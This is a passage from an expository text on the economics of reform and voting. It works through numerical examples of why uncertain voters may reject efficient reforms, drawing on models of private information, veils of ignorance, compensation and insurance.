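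In a large electorate, the road can fail even when information is not scarce. Suppose each resident has an even chance of having learned her type. On average, 30 informed winners vote yes, while 20 informed losers and 50 uncertain residents vote no. The road fails by 70 to 30, the same count as when 30 shopkeepers were known to gain. If everyone's information were public, the uncertain residents would see that 30 of them would win and 20 would lose. They would each expect to gain $140, and the road would pass by 80 to 20, with only the informed losers against it.

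For large electorates in which a fixed share *q* of voters will win, Ali and colleagues derive an exact condition. The reform can fail in this way if its polarization ratio is above

(*q* − 1/2) / (1 − *q*).

The reform is worthwhile for the average voter as long as the ratio is below *q*/(1 − *q*). The last column of the table uses their result on how many voters can be informed before this equilibrium breaks down.

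| Share of winners | Vulnerable if the polarization ratio is above | Worthwhile if the ratio is below | Share of voters who can be informed, if the ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 1.04 | Up to 98% |
| 60% | 0.25 | 1.5 | Up to 75% |
| 67% | 0.5 | 2 | Up to 50% |
| 75% | 1 | 3 | Not vulnerable |
| 90% | 4 | 9 | Not vulnerable |

Reforms that help only a bare majority are the most vulnerable, because if half the electorate are winners, hardly any of the other voters can be. The road, with 60% winners and a loss-to-gain ratio of 0.8, could fail with up to about 69% of voters informed.

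### News about totals and news about who gains

What voters learn matters as much as how many of them learn it. If news concerns only the number of winners, anything that encourages one informed voter would encourage everybody. Ali and colleagues prove that the reform is then advantageously correlated at any polarization ratio. If news concerns only who will win, one person's good news lowers everyone else's odds of winning, and the reform is adversely correlated once the polarization ratio is high enough. There are always ratios at which the reform is adversely correlated but still worthwhile.

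Ali, Mihm and Siga contrast Ronald Reagan's 1982 statement that "Free trade serves the cause of economic progress" with Donald Trump's 2016 claim that insiders were growing rich while the American people grew poorer. They argue that a message like Trump's can turn voters against a policy without changing anyone's estimate of its total benefit.

### Elites and stricter voting rules

The basic model treats all voters alike. Ali and colleagues also consider an elite minority that is more likely to gain than everyone else, and find that its presence makes the other voters more suspicious.

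Suppose that five people vote on a reform that gives each winner 5 and takes 7 from each loser, with an 80% chance of three winners and a 20% chance of five. A voter needs a 58% chance of winning to break even. If all five have the same prospects, each has a 68% chance. Learning that two others will win lowers a voter's chance to 64%, which is still above the break-even point, so the reform passes.

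Now suppose that one of the five, the elite voter, is sure to win. The other four each have a 60% chance of winning, so their expected gain is still 0.2. The elite voter always votes yes, so an uncertain voter is pivotal when exactly one of the other three uncertain voters votes yes. That one vote is weaker evidence that everyone will win than two would be, and the elite voter still takes one of the winning places. Given that she is pivotal, the uncertain voter's chance of winning falls to 56%, and she votes no.

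Requiring more votes for a reform also increases the danger, because a pivotal voter must then suppose that more of the others have had good news. The road would be safe if it needed 28 votes out of 100, but not if it needed 30 or more. If it needed 60, an uncertain resident would be pivotal only when 59 others had voted yes. If those 59 were all informed winners, only one of the remaining 41 people, including the resident, would gain.

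### How the model differs from the 1991 argument

In Fernandez and Rodrik's 1991 model, uncertain voters reject a reform because they expect to lose from it. Uncertain voters in Ali, Mihm and Siga's model reject it even though they expect to gain, which could not happen in the 1991 model because no voter there has private information. The example with an elite voter falls between the two models. If the other four voters had expected to lose, one known winner would have been enough to produce the 1991 result.

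In the 1991 argument, the range of vulnerable reforms is widest when known winners are just short of half the electorate. For a reform with 60% winners, the range then runs from a polarization ratio of about 0.25 to 1.5, the same limits as in the table above. Private information can therefore make as many reforms vulnerable as the 1991 argument does in its widest case, even when there are no known winners.

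Ali and colleagues say, in the remark quoted earlier, that the ex ante optimal policy always wins in the 1991 setting. This is true only if "optimal" refers to the majority's expected payoff rather than everyone's. In the first 1991 example, the reform fails even though a person who did not yet know which sector she would belong to would choose it.

This distinction does not arise in the basic 2025 model, because all voters have the same prospects and each one's expected payoff equals the average. Ali and colleagues describe the 1991 result, "roughly put", as zero-sum thinking in a zero-sum setting. But the example is not zero-sum, since the winners gain 0.12 in total and the losers lose 0.08.

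The 1991 result is more robust in one respect, because an uncertain voter needs only to work out her own odds and votes no whatever she expects the others to do. In the new model, her vote depends on how she thinks other uncertain voters will behave.

The new model does not necessarily favor the status quo either, because the worse policy can win whether it is the existing one or the proposed change. *The Perverse Politics of Polarization* (Ali, Mihm and Siga 2017), an early version, covers both cases. In its main example, five voters reject free trade although three of them would gain. In a further model, uncertain voters might adopt a bad reform that they later reverse.

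### Would voters settle on the worse outcome?

One objection is that voters would find a good equilibrium, since one always exists and all three people in the first example would prefer that uncertain voters vote yes. Ali and colleagues reply that we shouldn't take such coordination for granted, especially in a large electorate whose members never meet while they all know that nobody is informed.

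The reply is reasonable, but the bad equilibrium in the example is fragile. With λ = 0.1, Ann should vote no only if she thinks that each of the others, when uncertain, has less than about a 7% chance of voting yes. Above that threshold, a yes vote comes too often from someone who knows nothing to serve as a warning. The threshold never exceeds 8%, whatever the value of λ, and it approaches zero as information becomes scarcer. So the suspicion can sustain itself only if almost all uncertain voters share it.

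Another difficulty is that nothing distinguishes the one sanguine voter in the five-person example from the other four. Ali and colleagues show that if all uncertain voters must follow the same plan, defeating the reform requires a stronger form of adverse correlation. The three-person example meets this condition, but the five-person example does not, so the reform would pass there. The theorem therefore shows that private information can defeat a good reform, but not how often it would.

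### Do people reason as if their vote were decisive?

The model also requires voters to consider what would follow if their own vote were decisive, which it almost never is. If half the town is informed and the uncertain residents vote no, the chance that an uncertain resident will decide the vote on the road is about one in 25 million. Ali and colleagues suggest that each voter could instead stand for a group, such as the workers in one industry, who vote in their common interest. One of a few large groups is much more likely to be decisive than a single person.

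Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, tested whether people can make this kind of inference. They paired 86 participants at Penn State University and asked each pair to choose between a safe and a risky option. The safe option paid both people $12 in some rounds and $16 in others. The risky one paid each of them $10 or $20, with equal chances, and took effect only if both voted for it. Their interests were aligned in some rounds, so that both would get the same amount from the risky option, and opposed in others, so that one would get $20 and the other $10.

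One member of the pair knew how the risky option would turn out, and the other knew only whether their interests were aligned. The uninformed person's vote mattered only if the informed partner had voted for the risky option, presumably because it paid the partner $20. The uninformed person should therefore have chosen the risky option whenever their interests were aligned and never when they were opposed. For comparison, participants also played rounds in which neither person was informed.

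| Safe option pays | Interests | Chose risky, partner informed | Chose risky, neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | Opposed | 48% | 78% |
| $12 | Aligned | 86% | 88% |
| $16 | Opposed | 1% | 4% |
| $16 | Aligned | 33% | 8% |

An informed partner changed people's choices in the predicted direction, and the change was large in the first and last rows. But only 21% of participants made the right choice in all four situations. More participants correctly distrusted a partner than correctly trusted one. When interests were opposed, 52% were right in both rounds, compared with 30% when interests were aligned.

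Voting for the risky option in the first row was a mistake that cost participants an average of only 40 cents, given how informed partners actually behaved. Failing to trust the partner in the last row cost about $1.90, yet two thirds of participants made that mistake.

Uncertainty about the partner explained part of the problem. When another 82 people played against a computer whose strategy they knew, 40% made every choice correctly. Afterwards, 89% of the group correctly answered every question about what the computer's vote implied. When they played again, 57% made every choice correctly. Most of the others had also answered all the questions correctly, so they understood the steps but did not combine them.

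Ali and colleagues think that people learn distrust from experience more readily than trust, because someone who wrongly trusts an informed partner loses money and notices, while someone who wrongly plays safe never finds out what the risky option would have paid. Results from two further groups supported this. After rounds in which people saw only their own payoffs, 78% chose correctly whenever interests were opposed and 63% whenever they were aligned. When people also saw what the risky option would have paid, the figures were 82% and 76%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

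The experiment supports the voting model's claim that people become wary when someone with opposed interests may know more, but it doesn't test the rest of the model. Participants knew that their partner was informed, and they did not have to guess how other uncertain people would vote. In an election where information is scarce, voters would have to draw the same inference from a yes vote they have not seen, cast by someone who is probably as uncertain as they are.

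### A habit of mind or a response to the situation

Psychologists usually treat zero-sum thinking as a trait that varies from person to person. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, measured it in a survey of 20,400 US residents. People who thought in more zero-sum terms were more likely to support redistribution, affirmative action based on race and gender, and tighter limits on immigration. Chinoy and colleagues traced the outlook partly to the experiences of respondents and their ancestors, including how upwardly mobile their families had been.

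If people carry this outlook from one issue to the next, we may not need a theory of pivotal voters to explain why they distrust a trade agreement. Ali and colleagues present their account as a complement to this explanation. A trait can explain why some people are more suspicious than others of the same policy, while the model predicts how the same person's suspicion varies across policies, depending on how much losers lose, how many people win and what kind of news is available. A survey of general attitudes can't separate the two explanations, but an experiment that presented the same voters with different policies could.

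The trait might also help explain which equilibrium voters reach, since people who already see politics as a contest will expect others to vote suspiciously. Ali has continued to develop the idea, and in a 2026 episode of the podcast Game Changer related it to organizations in which one side knows more than the other.

### The bank bailout and Brexit

Ali and colleagues apply the model to two well-known votes. On September 29, 2008, the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. Banks would clearly gain, while the benefit to everyone else was hard to judge, and protesters saw the plan as a transfer from Main Street to Wall Street. The House passed the bill on October 3, after one of the largest one-day market falls in US history. They interpret the crash as public news about the total benefit of a rescue, which made the banks' support less alarming.

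But the crash also made rejecting the bill look more harmful, which would have given legislators a reason to change their votes even if they had never wondered what the banks knew. Ali and colleagues themselves note evidence that members of Congress responded to their constituents and to contributions from the financial industry.

Before the 2016 Brexit referendum, most analysts expected leaving the European Union to harm the British economy. The Leave campaign treated the elite's support for membership as a sign that ordinary people would be better off outside, and Nigel Farage spoke of "a coalition of the politicians against the people". In the model's terms, leaving was the inferior policy, and it defeated the status quo.

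The model fits Leave voters only if many of them believed, from their own information, that membership was better for them but voted against it because of what others might know. Ali and colleagues offer no evidence of this. Many may have expected to gain from leaving, or cared about something other than income.

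## When shared uncertainty makes agreement easier

In most of the models so far, people's uncertainty about their own prospects makes good reforms harder to pass. An older tradition in philosophy and economics holds that the same uncertainty helps people agree. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor has no reason to choose laws that favor the rich, so people who all lack this knowledge may agree on laws that would otherwise divide them. They choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, meaning that nobody knows their own place in the outcome when they decide.

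### Three versions of the veil

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that we judge societies morally when we choose among them as if we had an equal chance of being any of their members. A rational person in that position would pick the society with the highest average welfare. If we measure welfare in dollars, she would build the town's road, which brings the average resident $140.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered real people choosing a constitution. Nobody can tell which side she will be on in the many later votes, so each person looks for rules that would serve her tolerably well on either side. A long series of decisions also lowers the risk of losing overall. A resident has a 40% chance of losing from a single road. If the town built ten such roads, with new winners drawn at random each time, her chance of ending up worse off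 overall would be only about 17%.

John Rawls, who named the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), assumed that people behind it do not know the odds either, and argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position they might occupy. He meant this as a test for a society's basic institutions, not for single projects. If everyone in the town started out equally well off, someone who applied the same caution to the road would reject it because 40 people would end up $400 poorer. *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2017) uses more recent work on decisions under risk to defend a position between the two, in which everyone's interests count but those of the worse off count more.

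Fernandez and Rodrik's voters resemble Harsanyi's chooser because they know the odds and do not mind risk. When they are all equally uncertain, they approve every reform with a positive average payoff. The agreement breaks down when some voters know whether they will gain and others do not, as in the town with 30 known winners. A resident there who did not know whether she owned one of the shops by the junction would vote for the road.

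In politics, people learn over time who will gain from a reform, and they can often choose whether to wait for that information. Philosophers can instead stipulate that everyone is behind the veil of ignorance.

### Two regions and one factory

A legislature must decide whether to fund a railway through two regions. If it does, a company will open a factory in one of them, but the company has not announced which. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses this example to introduce a model in which two factions must both approve a project. Each would pay a cost *c*, and only one would receive a benefit of 1. At any moment they can approve the project or wait, but while they wait, they may learn which faction would benefit. If they do, the other faction blocks the project forever.

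If both factions believe that A will benefit with probability *p*, faction A expects *p* − *c* and faction B expects 1 − *p* − *c*. Both can support the project only if *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*. If the factory is worth $1,000 to each resident of the region that gets it, and the railway costs every resident of both regions $300, then *c* is 0.3 and *p* must be between 30% and 70%. When *c* is above one half, no such range exists, and if the regions are of equal size, the railway would cost more than it brought in.

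News arrives at the rate λa if the factory is going to A and λb if it is going to B. If the rates are equal, silence carries no information, and the legislature approves the railway either at once or never. Ginzburg concentrates on the case where news in A's favor would arrive faster. The longer the silence lasts, the less likely it is that A will get the factory. If *p*₀ is the initial belief, the belief after a time *t* without news is

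*p* = 1 / {1 + [(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀] × exp[(λa − λb)*t*]}.

Faction A's prospects only get worse during the silence, so it wants approval immediately and votes yes until *p* falls to *c*. Faction B has a reason to hold out, because each quiet month lowers the chance that it will pay for A's factory. But waiting also postpones the benefit, and it gives time for news that B has won, which would lead A to block the railway. If B had only these considerations to weigh, it would switch to yes when *p* reached

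1 / {1 + [(λa + *r*)/(λb + *r*)] × *c*/(1 − *c*)},

where *r* is the discount rate. If A would drop out before that, B switches at the last moment when A still agrees.

### Why a costlier railway can be likelier to pass

Ginzburg plots one case in which A starts with a 60% chance of getting the factory. If the unit of time is ten years, people discount the future at 10% a year, and news arrives at a rate of 3.5 a year if the site is in A and 0.3 a year if it is in B. The formula for beliefs becomes

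*p* = 1 / [1 + (0.4/0.6) × exp(3.2*t*)],

with *t* in years. The belief falls from 60% to 53% after one month without news and to 40% after three months. It reaches 30% after about 4.7 months.

At a cost of $300, B would like to wait until *p* fell to 21%, but A stops supporting the railway at 30%. B therefore votes yes at 30%, and the railway passes if no news arrives in the first 4.7 months. The probability of no news for that long is about 25% if the site is in A and about 89% if it is in B. Since there is a 60% chance that the site is in A, the overall chance of approval is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 89%, or about 51%.

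At a cost of $400, A drops out at 40% instead of 30%. B now has to give in after three months, when there has been less time for news to arrive, and the chance of approval rises to 62%.

| Cost per resident | Belief at approval | Wait without news | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 60% | None | 100% |
| $100 | 50% | 1.5 months | 77% |
| $200 | 31% | 4.6 months | 52% |
| $250 | 25% | 5.6 months | 46% |
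| $300 | 30% | 4.7 months | 51% |
| $400 | 40% | 3.0 months | 62% |
| $500 | 50% | 1.5 months | 77% |

Up to $250, a higher cost makes B more careful and so lengthens the wait. Above $250, A's impatience determines how long the wait is. A $500 railway would only break even, yet it is as likely to pass as a $100 one.

Nobody is better off with the more expensive railway. When the cost rises from $300 to $400, B's expected gain falls from about $195 per resident to about $120. A's expected gain is zero at either cost, because the railway wins approval just when A has become indifferent to it.

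A faction can also gain by making its own victory less likely. If A started with a 50% chance of getting the factory instead of 60%, B would reach its switching point sooner. At a cost of $200, this would raise the chance of approval from 52% to 67% and A's expected gain from about $53 to $70. Ginzburg concludes that A's representatives might propose a route that is less convenient for their own region.

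### Too much waiting, and the case for a deadline

At a cost of $300, approving the railway immediately would give A an expected gain of $300 per resident and B $100, for an average of $200 if the regions are equally large. B still prefers to wait, because waiting raises its own expected gain to $195. A's expected gain then falls to zero, and the average falls to about $98. The possibility of learning where the factory will go therefore eliminates about half of the railway's expected value.

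A rule that the legislature must approve the railway today or never would prevent this. B would prefer to wait, but it would rather have $100 than nothing. Ginzburg proves that a compulsory delay never increases the total expected gain in this model, while a deadline often does. A deadline doesn't help when the project is expensive and faction A is small enough, because B's gain from waiting then counts for more. At a cost of $300, a deadline stops helping if fewer than 16% of people live in region A.

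In Strulovici's model, by contrast, groups learn too little because people learn only by trying the reform, and a majority can end the trial. In Ginzburg's model, factions learn by waiting, and either faction can make the other wait.

Ginzburg suggests that the model may help explain why so many transport projects run over budget and disappoint. But everyone in the model knows the cost from the start, so it better explains why legislatures approve expensive projects than why projects cost more than expected. The argument also depends on the absence of news always shifting beliefs in the same direction. If news could push opinion back and forth, A might also want to wait, and the argument would fail.

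### Voting on whether to find out

Legislatures can also decide to learn who will gain, for example by commissioning a study or running a pilot. Ginzburg and Guerra (2019), in *When collective ignorance is bliss*, asked when a committee would refuse such information even if it were free.

In the working version of the paper, Ginzburg and Guerra (2017) give an example with three people who vote by majority. A reform will have one of two sets of effects, X or Y, with equal chances.

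| | Payoff under X | Payoff under Y |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | −1 |
| Bob | −1 | 3 |
| Claire | −3 | −3 |

Without information, Anna and Bob each expect to gain 1, so they pass the reform. If the committee learns that X is true, Bob joins Claire and they reject it. If the committee learns that Y is true, Anna joins Claire instead. The reform would fail either way, so Anna and Bob vote against getting the information.

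The general condition for majority rule follows from counting votes. Claire is a known loser, and other committees may also have known winners. The remaining members, whom Ginzburg and Guerra call independents, gain only under X or only under Y. If X is true, the reform's lead is the number of known winners minus known losers, plus the number of X-independents minus Y-independents. If Y is true, the second difference changes sign. When the second difference is no larger in size than the first, the committee makes the same decision whatever it learns. Information then cannot benefit a majority, and it harms one if the committee would have decided differently without it.

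Ignorance can hurt or help the group as a whole. Anna, Bob and Claire together lose 1 from their reform, so a rule that forced them to learn their own outcomes first would prevent that loss. If Claire stood to lose only 0.1, the same rule would block a reform with a total gain of 1.9.

Ginzburg and Guerra tested the condition on 144 students in Colombia, who played 20 rounds in changing committees of three. A safe option paid every member 10 tokens. The other option paid each member between 1 and 19, depending on whether a hidden color was red or blue, and all members could see one another's possible payoffs. Each committee first voted on whether to reveal the color and then chose an option. Of the 960 committee decisions, half met the condition for ignorance. Those committees voted to learn the color 29% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest.

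In theory the figures should have been close to zero and 100%, so people made many mistakes, but the difference is large and was similar whether information was free or carried a small fee. This difference does not show that people feared the information, because the condition includes both committees that information would have harmed and committees whose decision it could not have changed. In the second kind, a member might vote no simply because she saw no point in knowing. The fee did reduce how often committees chose to learn, from 67% of the time when information was free to 28% when it cost each member four tenths of a token, or about one cent.

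An earlier paper, *Allocation of Information by Majority Decisions* (Gersbach 1992), seems to contradict the theory, because in its model a majority always wants public information. There, the median voter on the project is also the median voter on whether to get information. That voter's preference prevails whatever the news, so he or she has no reason to avoid it. Anna and Bob are not in that position, because each of them loses control of the decision in one of the two cases. Gersbach later proved a more general result in *Public information and social choice* (2000). For any decision rule that meets three general conditions, and for any group of voters, there is some set of payoffs under which public information makes that group worse off.

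Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026), in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, show how to tell the cases apart under any voting rule. They compare the value of information to a person in a group with its value if she decided alone. She has more reason to want information if the group would decide against her wishes without it, and less if the group would do so once informed.

In one example, Jane will either lose 1 or gain 6 from a change, with equal chances. Deciding alone, she would pay up to 0.5 to know which, since half of the time she would avoid a loss of 1. The information is worth nothing to her in a group that would adopt the change whatever it learned. It is worth 3 to her in a group that would reject the change without the information but decide as she wishes with it. Figueroa and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the early stopping in Strulovici's model, where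 voters start out alike and disagree only after they learn. In their experiment, students who voted alongside two computer players behaved as predicted when the information could change which option they preferred, but the results were inconclusive when it could not.

### Telling voters only the average

A government that knows who will gain from a reform might publish only the average effect. Van der Straeten and Yamashita (2023) show in *On the veil-of-ignorance principle* that this can raise the expected total gain under majority rule.

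Suppose three people vote on a reform. Each privately knows part of its effect on her, which is equally likely to be anything from −$400 to $400. The government knows the rest, which is a gain of $200 for one person, a loss of $200 for another and nothing for the third. If it tells them who is who, their expected total gain from the vote is $137.50. If it tells them only that the part it knows averages zero, their expected total gain is $150. The reform passes half of the time in both cases. The gains and losses the government knows about cancel out, so they don't affect the total, but voters who know their own share will vote partly on it. When they don't know it, a yes vote is, on average, better evidence of a large private gain.

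In this version, the result holds only if the government's information matters little enough compared with what voters know privately. In a revision, Van der Straeten and Yamashita (2025) also let the planner choose the voting rule and found that full transparency is strictly worse than publishing the anonymous average.

The advice applies when the government's silence leaves voters equally uncertain about the public part. It would not get the road approved in the town where 30 shopkeepers already know they will gain, because the other residents know the average too and still vote no.

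### Climate agreements before the science is in

Joining a treaty is voluntary, so a country will join only if it expects to do at least as well inside it as outside. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that countries are therefore more likely to agree to cut pollution if they negotiate before they know which of them will gain most. If better science reveals this before they negotiate, it could leave the world worse off.

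The model has three countries. Suppose each unit of pollution cut, by any country, is worth 1 to the first country, 2 to the second and 3 to the third. Cutting *x* units costs a country *x*²/2. Countries that sign a treaty choose the cuts that are best for them as a group.

Before the countries learn which is which, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit cut. If all three sign, each cuts 6 units and expects a net benefit of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one stays out, it cuts 2 units and the others cut 4 each, so it expects 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. It does equally well either way, and the model assumes that it signs.

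After the countries learn their benefits, the one with the benefit of 1 would get 18 − 18 = 0 from a treaty among all three. It would get 11 − 0.5 = 10.5 outside the treaty, so it refuses to join. The other two cannot sustain a treaty between themselves, because the country with the benefit of 2 would get 9.5 inside it and 10 if everyone acted alone. All three therefore act alone, and their total gain is 29 instead of 54.

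The result in this example is delicate, because the early treaty survives on an exact tie and must bind the country that later discovers it has gained nothing. Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, a later paper with the same main title, extended the model to any number of countries. With four or more, three sign if they negotiate early and two if they negotiate late, so most stay out in both cases when there are many countries. They also found that learning first is better when the uncertainty concerns the size of a benefit that all countries share equally, because countries can then match their cuts to it. Both they and Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, found that the advantage of early talks may disappear if countries can pay one another to join.

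### Revealing types under majority rule and under unanimity

Three of the roads from the discussion of Ciccone's objection show how the effect of revealing types depends on the voting rule. The middle column assumes that 30 of the winners know they will gain and that everyone else can see who they are.

| Winners and losers among 100 residents | Nobody knows their type | 30 known winners | Everyone knows their type |
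|---|---|---|---|
| 60 gain $500, 40 lose $400 | Passes under both rules | Fails under both rules | Passes by majority, fails under unanimity |
| 40 gain $500, 60 lose $200 | Passes under both rules | Fails under both rules | Fails under both rules |
| 60 gain $500, 40 lose $1,000 | Fails under both rules | Fails under both rules | Passes by majority, fails under unanimity |

When a reform needs everyone's consent, revealing who will gain and who will lose can turn approval into rejection but never the reverse, so supporters have good reason to seek consent before voters find out.

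Under majority rule, disclosure can help or hurt a road's chances of approval, and for the first road the effect reverses as more voters' types are revealed. A government that has already revealed some of the winners may do better to reveal the rest than to stop there. But the same disclosure would also lead voters to approve the third road, which is inefficient.

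## Compensation, insurance and step-by-step reform

Supporters of a reform can also reduce the losses it would impose, even if voters remain uncertain about who will lose. The winners from an efficient reform could pay the losers and still come out ahead, and uncertain voters would then have no reason to block it.

### The smallest payment that would pass the reform

Suppose the first 1991 example has 100 voters, and each winner gains $300 while each loser loses $300. Forty voters know they will gain. Of the other 60, 20 will gain and 40 will lose, but none of them knows which group they are in, so each expects to lose $100.

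Suppose that all 60 winners will share the cost of compensating the 40 losers. If each loser receives *T*, each winner pays 2*T*/3, and an uncertain voter's expected gain is

1/3 × (300 − 2*T*/3) + 2/3 × (*T* − 300) = 4*T*/9 − 100.

The smallest payment that stops her from opposing the reform is therefore $225, or three quarters of a loser's loss. The table compares this with two other ways of bringing an uncertain voter's expected loss to zero.

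| Who pays whom | Each recipient gets | Each known winner pays | A new winner ends with | A loser ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known winners pay all 60 uncertain voters | $100 | $150 | +$400 | −$200 |
| Known winners pay the 40 losers | $150 | $150 | +$300 | −$150 |
| All 60 winners pay the 40 losers | $225 | $150 | +$150 | −$75 |

A known winner pays $150 in every case. Uncertain voters as a group expect to lose $6,000, and only people outside the group can make up that loss, because payments from the group's future winners to its future losers leave each member's expected gain unchanged. The known winners can afford to cover the loss because they stand to gain $12,000. Known winners can always afford this if the reform is efficient.

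Paying all 60 uncertain voters is cheaper than paying only the 11 needed for a majority if the unpaid voters can make counter-offers freely. Paying 11 voters $100 each would cost $1,100, but the other 49 would still expect to lose $4,900 between them and could defeat the reform by winning back a single vote. To prevent this, the known winners would have to pay each of the 11 about $5,000.

### When voters can believe a promise of compensation

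Fernandez and Rodrik replied that the majority after the reform may refuse to pay. By then 60 people know they have won, and if each owes $150, they can use their majority to cancel the debt. Uncertain voters can foresee this, so they ignore the promise and reject the reform.

Paying compensation before workers in the losing sector learn whether they will gain would solve the problem, but the known winners would have to pay $6,000 before they had gained anything. They could instead promise yearly payments to everyone who used to work in the losing sector, including those who have since gained. The 60 recipients would outnumber the 40 payers, so they could vote to keep the payments, but they could also vote to raise them. The tax office would have to distinguish people who had recently moved into the winning sector from those who had always worked there.

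Fernandez and Rodrik left the question of compensation open, adding that only a study of particular bargaining games could settle it. Jain and Mukand (2003), in *Redistributive Promises and the Adoption of Economic Reform*, addressed it with a model in which voters elect a fellow citizen who then acts in his or her own interest. According to Rubinchik-Pessach and Wang (2005), in *Does It Take a Tyrant to Carry Out a Good Reform?*, people in this model resist the reform because they do not know who will hold power and so whether they will be compensated.

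If politicians act this way, a promise to compensate losers is easier to believe when the losers will be a majority. Suppose each winner gains $500, each loser loses $300, and the government can collect up to 80% of the winners' gains. As before, 40 of the 100 voters know they will gain.

If 20 of the other 60 will also gain, the winners will hold power and pay the losers nothing. Each uncertain voter then expects to lose about $33, so the reform fails, even though it would raise total income by $18,000. If only 5 of the 60 will gain, the 55 losers will hold power and tax the winners. Each winner will keep $100, and each loser will receive $327, which more than covers the loss. The reform passes unanimously, though it raises total income by only $6,000. Uncertain voters accept the less valuable reform because they expect to control how the gains are divided.

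### When early success stops a reform

Voters can also abandon a reform halfway because of who controls the gains. *Walk the Line* (Jain, Majumdar and Mukand, 2013) studies a reform with two stages. Nobody knows beforehand how many people will win in the first stage. After that stage, the group in power decides whether to continue and how heavily to tax the winners.

In an example with the same gains, losses and tax limit, the second stage would turn eight more losers into winners, but nobody knows which eight. The first stage cannot be undone. If it has produced 40 winners, each loser is $33 worse off after compensation. The second stage would raise the number of winners to 48, so losers would remain in power and keep collecting the tax. Each of the 60 losers can expect to end up $73 ahead, so they continue.

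If the first stage has instead produced 45 winners, each loser is already $27 ahead after compensation. The second stage would raise the number of winners to 53, a majority, and they would stop paying compensation. Each current loser would then have an 8 in 55 chance of gaining $500 and would otherwise lose $300, an expected loss of about $184. The losers therefore stop the reform, even though the second stage would add $6,400 to total income in either case.

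Better tax collection can make this worse. If the government could collect only 20% of the winners' gains, each loser would be $218 worse off after the more successful first stage and would prefer to continue. Jain and colleagues found that better tax collection hinders reforms in which people learn gradually whether they will gain or lose, because losers then have more to lose by giving up power.

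They offer the model as an explanation for a pattern that Stokes (2001) described in Latin America, where opposition sometimes grew as the economy improved, including in Peru under Alberto Fujimori and Argentina between 1989 and 1996. Van Wijnbergen and Willems attributed a similar pattern to the falling odds that people who had not yet gained would ever do so. If falling odds are the reason, people who are still uncertain should turn against a successful reform even where nobody receives compensation. Opposition should instead be strongest where losers receive the most compensation and are close to losing their majority if the reason is control over taxes.

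### Compensation that discourages people from adapting

Compensation can also reduce the gains meant to fund it. In the earlier example of yearly votes on a tariff cut, 10 workers were already exporters, and the other 90 could take a $40 course to find out whether they were suited to exporting.

Suppose the cut is in force for one year. The course gives a worker one chance in three of turning a loss of $30 into a gain of $150. That chance is worth $60 on average, which is more than the course costs. If the government taxes everyone who gains to fully compensate everyone who stays, then with 40 winners and 60 losers, each winner would pay $45. Moving would then raise a worker's income by only $105, and one chance in three of that is worth $35, less than the price of the course. Nobody would take it, and the ten exporters would owe $2,700 to compensate 90 losers.

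A fixed payment to all 90, whether or not they move, would keep the course worthwhile as long as the government did not tax the movers to pay for it. Dixit and Londregan argue in *Redistributive Politics and Economic Efficiency* that governments often do the opposite and subsidize or protect declining industries, which rewards people for staying in them. They trace this partly to the same problem, that politicians later have reason to break their promises. Jain and Majumdar (2020) reached a related conclusion, that better tax collection always helps a worthwhile reform pass if the winners and losers are already fixed, but may not help if people have to invest to win.

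Even a government that keeps its promises may not know how much to pay. In Rubinchik-Pessach and Wang's model, everyone benefits equally from a new arrangement, but the cost of switching differs from person to person. If the government knows these costs, it can spread them so that everyone pays the average, and every reform with a positive total gain can go ahead. If only the individuals know their costs, someone who could switch for $20 has a reason to say it would cost $150. Some good reforms then become impossible unless the government can threaten to punish people who refuse to switch. Fernandez and Rodrik's voters cannot exaggerate in this way before the vote, because they do not yet know their own costs.

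A reform can avoid both false claims and broken promises by letting people keep what they already have. In the 1980s China left many planned deliveries and prices in place and allowed enterprises to sell additional output at market prices. People who depended on the plan therefore did not have to rely on a future payment from those who did well in the market.

### Insuring people against losing

People who fear losing from a reform might insure one another before they learn whether they will gain or lose. This works well in the town where nobody knows who will gain from the road. Residents could agree that each of the 60 winners will pay $360 into a pool and each of the 40 losers will draw $540 from it. Everyone would then be certain to end up $140 better off, so even a very cautious resident would vote for the road.

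The same arrangement does not help in the first 1991 example. If the 60 uncertain voters insure one another, the 20 winners among them gain $6,000 in total and the 40 losers lose $12,000, so each member is left with a certain loss of $100. This equals the expected value of the gamble they faced without insurance, and because Fernandez and Rodrik's voters do not care about risk, removing it does not change their votes. To do that, the pool would need money from the known winners, who have no reason to join voluntarily.

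A compulsory pool of all 100 voters would leave each of them $60 better off, so the reform would pass unanimously. But once people knew their types, the 60 winners would each gain another $240 by abolishing the pool. Insurance that winners pay for depends on the same promise as compensation. Like compensation, it also weakens the incentive to adapt, because a worker fully insured against staying in a declining industry gains less by leaving it.

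Friehe (2008), in *Insurance, Pooling, and Resistance to Reform*, applied the 1991 argument to insurance. Under the status quo, everyone must belong to one pool, whatever their risk. The reform would let insurers separate people by risk as they learned more about them. Most people have below-average risk and would gain, but some of them do not know it, so the reform fails.

Suppose that 60 of 100 people are low-risk, with expected insurance claims of $700 a year, and the other 40 are high-risk, with expected claims of $1,300. The common premium is $940. Forty of the low-risk people know their risk. The remaining 60 people, 20 low-risk and 40 high-risk, do not know theirs. If insurers separated people by risk, these 60 would at first pay the average for their group, $1,100. They would therefore vote to keep the common pool, although the 60 low-risk people would eventually pay less without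 it.

If premiums only cover claims, this reform has no total gain, because the good risks save what the bad risks pay extra. So if some people know that they will gain, those who are uncertain must lose on average. Rejecting the reform denies a majority lower premiums but does not make the group as a whole poorer. If people also dislike risk, rejecting it preserves a valuable form of insurance, because the common pool protects them against learning that they are bad risks.

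### Starting with part of a reform

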